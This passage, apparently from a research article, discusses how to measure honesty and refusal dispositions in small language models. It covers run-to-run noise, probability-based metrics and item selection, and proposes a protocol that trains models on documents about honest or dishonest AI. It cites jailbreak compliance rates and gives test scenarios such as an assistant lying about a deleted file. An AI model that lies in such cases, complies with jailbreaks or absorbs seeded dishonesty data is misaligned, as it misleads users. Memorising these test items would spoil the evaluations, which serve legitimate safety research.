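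Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar in ordinary pretraining runs. They used the same family of models as *PolyPythias*, again with ten runs of each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Given the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, the model should predict 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten runs at 160M and all ten at 410M did.

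The ability appeared suddenly, often between one saved checkpoint and the next, and at different times in different runs. It appeared when the model's attention heads, which control how it uses earlier tokens, began to focus on the relevant part of the sequence. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the model had lacked the ability because it hadn't yet learned these patterns.

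A mean and a standard deviation describe such results badly. Suppose ten runs of an invented data recipe choose the honest action in the following percentages of scenarios:

50, 49, 51, 50, 80, 50, 49, 81, 51, 79

The scores have a mean of 59% and a standard deviation of 14.5 points. If they followed a bell curve, we would expect more than 60% of runs to score between 51% and 79%, but none do. Seven runs appear to answer at chance, and three clearly favour honesty.

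If 30% of runs with this recipe end up in the honest group, a team that trains three has a 34% chance of getting no honest runs. Its scores would then all be close to 50%, so it would estimate that run-to-run noise is tiny and conclude with great confidence that the recipe has no effect. If another recipe raised the share of honest runs to 60%, the mean score would rise to 68%, even though the typical score within each group stayed the same. Detecting that difference in shares with 80% power would take about 42 runs per recipe.

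A continuous metric doesn't necessarily remove the split between runs. Zhao and colleagues still found separate groups when they used the probabilities that models gave to correct answers. The distribution of loss on ordinary training text, however, had a single peak, so a team can't assume that its runs are alike just because they predict text equally well.

Dispositions may also form separate groups, but this is a conjecture because neither of these papers measures honesty or refusal. The closest analogy is a grammar task that Zhao and colleagues gave to small models trained from scratch. The models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The examples fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and a shortcut based on word order. The models were then tested on new sentences, where a model that had learned the structural rule would score 100% and one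 that had learned the shortcut would score 0%.

Models with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Following one rule consistently resembles a disposition because the training data would have allowed the other. Each larger model was more consistent, but the larger models differed more from each other. If dispositions behave the same way, run-to-run noise could increase with size, and an estimate of that noise from small models would be too low for large ones.

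The difference between the 1.7B and 3B runs could also be due to chance. Perhaps only some runs at either size adopt the constitution's priorities, and the 3B run happened to be one of them. With a single early run at each size, we can't tell whether the change requires 3 billion parameters or happens occasionally at both sizes.

### What a null result can mean

Suppose a team trains 300M models on two data recipes and finds no difference in how often they choose a deceptive action. The simplest explanation is that the recipes affect this tendency equally, but the models may not have understood the scenarios. After post-training, Minder and colleagues' small models chose the letter of the first option about 95% of the time, regardless of its content. The researchers cancelled this bias by averaging over four answer orders, but averaging can't help if a model doesn't understand the actions.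 If the 300M models also fail comprehension questions, the null result provides almost no evidence about disposition.

The experiment may also have too little power. With three runs per recipe and the same noise as in the jailbreak test, a measured difference of zero has a 95% interval of about 8 points in either direction. A team could reasonably conclude that the recipes don't differ by 15 points, but not that they have the same effect. The team should also check whether one or two individual runs behave very differently from the rest.

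A tendency can also be present but not show up until after post-training. In Minder and colleagues' 3B base models, early reflections raised the constitution score only from 49.3% to 52.1%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and the dilemma score by 2.8 points. After post-training, the gains were 11.5 points on the constitution score and 18.2 on the dilemmas. The larger gain on the dilemmas appeared when the post-training answers expressed the same values as the reflections, but not when the original answers were used. Anyone who had tested only the base models might have concluded that a 3B model was too small to show the tendency.

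A team could narrow down the explanations by including a data change that should have a large effect. For example, Tice and colleagues have released their documents about aligned AI, which the team could add to one recipe to train a few extra 300M models. If those models choose the deceptive action much less often, the test can detect at least a strong effect at that size, and a null result for ordinary recipes becomes more informative. If the scores don't change, the team has no reason to think the test would have detected a subtler difference between the original recipes.

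## Can a better metric find differences that a simple rate misses?

Before paying for more runs or larger models, a team can try to get more information from the models it already has. Researchers who test capability in small models have several ways to do this, most of which only require scoring existing checkpoints differently.

### Scoring probabilities instead of choices

Magnusson and colleagues compared accuracy with four continuous metrics. For a question $x$ with correct answer $c^*$ and options $C$, they are:

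- correct probability: $P(c^* \mid x)$
- margin: $P(c^* \mid x) - \max_{c \neq c^*} P(c \mid x)$
- normalised probability: $P(c^* \mid x) \,/\, \sum_{c \in C} P(c \mid x)$
- total probability: $\sum_{c \in C} P(c \mid x)$

Each metric is averaged over all the questions. DataDecide used these averages from small models to predict which recipes would be more accurate at 1B parameters. Decision accuracy passed 80% on several benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, with 0.01% of the compute of a 1B run, which is roughly enough to train its 10-million-parameter model.

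The gains came from correct probability and total probability. Margin and normalised probability, which compare the answers with each other, mostly did no better than accuracy at small sizes. Total probability is the same whichever answer is correct, so it can't measure which answer a model prefers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text on the test's subject a model was trained on. This seems likely, because a model with 10 million parameters can't answer exam questions or write programs.

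Familiarity with a subject helps predict capability, since a corpus with more science text will probably teach a larger model more science. But a corpus with more text about lying could make a model more or less honest. Disposition tests therefore need a metric that compares the two actions, and those metrics gained the least.

Heineman and colleagues found similar gains with bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. When they used 150M models to predict the ranking of 1B models, switching to bits per byte raised decision accuracy from 74% to 95% on HellaSwag and from 46% to 77% on the mathematics test GSM8K. But their formula applies the same metric at both sizes, so the 95% and 77% figures show how well bits per byte at 150M predicts bits per byte at 1B, rather than accuracy at 1B. When Magnusson and colleagues used the probability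 of the correct answer to predict accuracy on mathematics tests, decision accuracy stayed close to chance.

A continuous metric can also look more precise than it is. Madaan and colleagues divided the average score by the seed noise, and this ratio rose on every test when they replaced accuracy with probabilities. But the average includes the score expected from guessing. The last two columns below show the ratio with that score subtracted from the average first.

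| Test | Average ÷ noise, accuracy | Average ÷ noise, probability | Lead over chance ÷ noise, accuracy | Lead over chance ÷ noise, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| PIQA | 199 | 1,641 | 70 | 53 |
| ARC Challenge | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| COPA (100 questions on cause and effect) | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |
| MMLU with letters | 52 | 348 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

By this measure, probabilities help on COPA and ARC Challenge but not on the other three tests. COPA has so few items that switching one from wrong to right raises accuracy by a whole percentage point. Probabilities would probably help on a small disposition test for the same reason. They help less on a test with thousands of items, because most of the noise there comes from real differences between runs, which affect probabilities too.

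Probability-based scores can also make predictions about larger models less accurate. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that several of these scores tracked accuracy closely ($R^2$ above 0.95). But predicting a larger model's accuracy by first predicting one of these scores gave an average relative error of more than 6%, compared with 2% when predicting accuracy directly from compute. Errors in the first step carried over into the second. A team that uses a small model's preference for honest endings to predict a large model's rate of honest choices would face the same problem, with much less data to fit the relationship.

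### The same choice with different margins

Suppose a scenario reads "The assistant has deleted a customer's file by mistake. When she asks about it, the assistant", and the two endings are "admits the mistake" and "says it never arrived". Three models, each trained on a different recipe, give these probabilities:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of admitting | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0400 |
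| Probability of lying | 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.0300 |
| Choice | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Margin | 0.0010 | 0.0035 | 0.0100 |
| Normalised probability of admitting | 57% | 89% | 57% |
| Log-probability margin | 0.29 | 2.08 | 0.29 |

All three models look equally honest by a simple count. But the log-probability margin, $\ln P(\text{admits}) - \ln P(\text{lies})$, is much larger for Model 2 than for Model 1, because Model 2's odds of admitting rather than lying are 8 to 1 and Model 1's are 4 to 3.

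Model 3 has the same odds as Model 1, but both endings are ten times as likely, perhaps because its corpus contains many customer-service stories. The ordinary margin makes Model 3 look the most honest of the three, because that margin grows when both probabilities rise by the same factor. The log-probability margin and the normalised probability don't have this problem, because they depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is the same for Models 1 and 3.

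They can still mislead if a recipe makes only one ending more familiar. If a corpus contains thousands of emails about parcels that never arrived, the dishonest ending becomes more likely for reasons unrelated to honesty. The risk is greatest when one recipe includes documents that resemble the test.

The length of the endings can have a similar effect. Suppose better data raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1. A 12-token ending gains 1.2 and a 4-token ending gains 0.4, so the margin shifts by 0.8 towards the longer ending. Dividing each ending's log-probability by its number of tokens removes this shift, because both averages rise by 0.1.

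Unlike dividing by length, averaging over several wordings of the endings reduces the effect of a familiar phrase. If a stock phrase shifts the margin by 0.8 in one of four wordings, it shifts the average by only 0.2. Testers can also put the same endings after a scenario in which the file never arrived. If a recipe raises the probability of "says it never arrived" just as much there, it has made the phrase itself more likely, and testers can subtract that effect.

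Testers should also search the corpora for the test items. Chang and colleagues removed prompts that shared eight-token sequences with their post-training data, and Lu and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with their safety text. Neither check would detect a paraphrase, so rewording the endings is still worthwhile.

### Averaging the last checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores from each model's last five checkpoints to reduce checkpoint noise. They used 60M models to predict how recipes would rank at 1B, scoring in bits per byte. Decision accuracy on the average of 30 tests rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Most individual tests changed by about a point or less, and a few got slightly worse.

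Averaging checkpoints should work for dispositions too, but it can't remove differences between runs. Heineman and colleagues averaged up to 20 checkpoints from each run before measuring run-to-run noise, so they measured the noise that remains after averaging. Suppose a disposition score has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and 1 point between checkpoints. Using one checkpoint per run gives total noise of 3.16 points ($\sqrt{9+1}$), and averaging five independent checkpoints lowers it to 3.03. The noise in neighbouring checkpoints is likely to be correlated, so the real improvement would be smaller.

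Scoring a few more checkpoints of a base model takes little compute. A refusal test takes more because each checkpoint needs its own post-training, and the team would usually do better to use that compute for another pretraining run.

### Choosing the most informative items

Some items add more noise than information. Heineman and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each MMLU subject, then added subjects to the test one at a time, starting with the highest ratio. Decision accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher with the top 16 subjects than with the full test. On AutoBencher, whose questions a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, it was 5 points higher with the top six topics than with the full set.

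Some evidence suggests that this removes bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But since MMLU has 57 subjects, about 7 would overlap by chance.

It is risky to choose prompts using the same models that will be tested on them. On a typical jailbreak prompt, a run's compliance rate differs by about 15 points from the usual rate for its recipe. If a team compares one run each of two equivalent recipes, the gap on a single prompt would therefore have a standard deviation of about 21 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve and the team keeps the 10% of prompts with the largest gaps in one direction, the average gap on those prompts will be about 37 points. Retesting the same models would give nearly the same result, because each run's peculiarities are stable, but new runs of both recipes would show no gap on average.

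Chang and colleagues guarded against part of this problem when they selected the tenth of prompts on which each model complied most. They used half of the model's answers to choose the prompts and the other half to measure its compliance, so lucky answers couldn't inflate the result. Another model built on the same base complied 99.4% as often on those prompts, and a model from a different run of the same recipe complied 93.1% as often. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe.

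A team comparing recipes should choose items using some pretraining runs and test them on others. If the team measures noise only between checkpoints, an item on which runs differ by chance could look like one of the best in the test.

Very short tests can make scores noisier. Madaan and colleagues tried sets of 100 questions that other researchers had selected to represent a full benchmark. The standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points on HellaSwag and from 0.80 to 1.80 on ARC Challenge. They also found that items that separated weaker models well often failed to separate stronger ones. A set of disposition items chosen at 150M might therefore work poorly at 1B.

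Filtering items can also change what a disposition test measures. If a filter keeps only the scenarios about lost files because the recipes differ most on those, the result is no longer a good measure of honesty in general. It would be safer to remove items that fail a comprehension check or that give different results when reworded, and to keep the mix of subjects fixed.

### Using text that a small model can predict

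Small base models predict ordinary prose much better than they handle test formats. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) used this to rank datasets by how well larger models trained on them would reason. A leading model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and a small model was scored on how well it predicted that reasoning, so it didn't have to solve the question itself.

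They gave more weight to tokens that the leading model was confident about. The contribution of token $t$ is

$$-\ln P_{\text{small}}(t) \times w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the leading model's probability for the token, averaged over its letters and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower totals are better. The aim is to count the essential steps of the reasoning more than layout and other incidental wording.

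Using DataDecide's recipes and models of 3.7 to 98 million parameters, they reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% for a 1.2B target, averaged over ARC Challenge and another multiple-choice test. Other metrics needed at least 100 times as much compute to do as well. In another experiment, they used a 1B model's scores during training to predict a 13B model's performance on six tests. The average $R^2$ was 0.304 with the small model's own accuracy, 0.867 with the unweighted reasoning and 0.874 with the weighted reasoning, so nearly all the improvement came from choosing better text.

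A disposition test would therefore use a short passage of ordinary prose instead of asking what the assistant would do. The passage might continue "I deleted your file by mistake, it wrote" in one version and "Your file never reached me, it wrote" in the other. The tester would compare the probabilities of the two versions, because the probability of the honest version alone would mostly measure how familiar the text is to the model.

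It would be better to leave out the weights, which added little. A leading model trained to be honest may be less confident when it writes the dishonest version, so its own disposition would affect the score. Text written by a language model could also favour a recipe with a lot of synthetic text, so people should write or rewrite at least some of the items.

Koh and colleagues tested only capabilities, and a disposition test in this form would still need a comprehension check.

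### Post-training before the test

A brief, identical post-training makes refusals measurable, but it adds noise, which accounted for 19% of the variance in compliance with jailbreaks.

*Safety for Whom?* suggests that this noise depends on what the tester counts. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter model on three datasets, with two seeds each, and compared the seeds after every pass through the data. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests, but 8.0 points for needless refusals on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound harmful. The study also found that longer training could reduce needless refusals while increasing harmful compliance. Two base models that learn at different speeds could therefore look different at a fixed stopping point. Testing at two or three points would help show this.

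The stage of post-training at which a team tests can matter even more than the metric. Lu and colleagues' copies with web text and safety text refused almost equally often until DPO, so a team that tested only before DPO would have missed the difference with any metric. The gap in lost refusals also depended on the test. It was 3.3 points on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and 16.2 points on the harmful requests in XSTest. Measuring lost refusals accounts for different starting points. It would also be useful for comparing data recipes, as long as the team reports the final rates too, since users only use the finished model.

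### A protocol with a positive control

A positive control is a recipe that should produce a known effect, such as one with added documents about aligned AI. The control has to suit the disposition and the stage at which the team will test it.

| Disposition | What to add to the data | Effect in earlier work | When to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic writing | 10% of text from 4chan | 8 to 15 points more toxic at 1B | Base model |
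| Keeping refusals | 500 million tokens of safety text at the end | 8.2 points less loss at 1B | Before and after DPO |
| Honest choices | About 1% of documents on well-behaved AI | 34 points fewer misaligned choices at 6.9B | Base model |
| Broader values | First-person reflections in 10% of documents | 18 points fewer risky choices at 3B | After post-training |

The reflections are a poor control for a base-model test because Minder and colleagues designed them so that post-training would attach the values to the assistant. The documents about AI are a better choice for honesty. The control would test whether they work in models below 1 billion parameters, which nobody has yet shown.

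For honesty at 300M, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Write about 1,000 scenarios as short stories, with an honest and a dishonest ending of similar length in several wordings. Add a comprehension question to each, and a version of the scenario in which neither ending is dishonest.
2. Choose the main metric before testing any models. A good choice is the log-probability margin per token, averaged over wordings, minus the same margin in the neutral version. Report the simple rate as well.
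3. Make two seeded recipes from one existing recipe, replacing 1% of its text with documents about AI that behaves honestly in one and dishonestly in the other. Keep the documents similar in style, and exclude any that match the test scenarios.
4. Train four models on each seeded recipe. Use one from each to find confusing or unstable items, then leave those two models out of the results.
5. Score the last five checkpoints of the remaining six models and average them. Compare the seeded recipes using the averages for each run.
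6. If the test can tell them apart, use the same items and metric on the ordinary recipes, with at least three runs of each. Estimate $Q$, and look at the individual runs in case they form separate groups.
7. Retest the recipes that differ most at 1B.

Two opposite controls help rule out familiarity as the cause of a change in score. Both sets of documents make stories about AI more familiar, but only a change in the preferred action should move the two scores in opposite directions. If both scores move the same way, the team should suspect the wording.

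The eight new models together would take less compute than one 1B run, since a 300M model in DataDecide takes about 8% of the compute of a 1B model, or roughly 60 H200 chip-hours each. The ordinary recipes should need no new training at this size, because a 300M run is well under DataDecide's compute cap for repeat runs.

With three runs on each side, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three run-to-run standard deviations. If the test finds no difference between the seeded recipes, the team should try a larger model or simpler stories before testing ordinary recipes. If it does find one, the team can repeat the control with 0.1% of the text instead of 1% to find out how small an effect the test can detect.

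The control also helps us judge how large a difference a null result could have missed. Suppose the two seeded recipes differ by six run-to-run standard deviations, and two ordinary recipes have the same average score. With three runs of each recipe, the 95% interval for the difference between the ordinary recipes is about ±2.3 standard deviations, so any real difference between them is probably less than 40% of the seeded difference.
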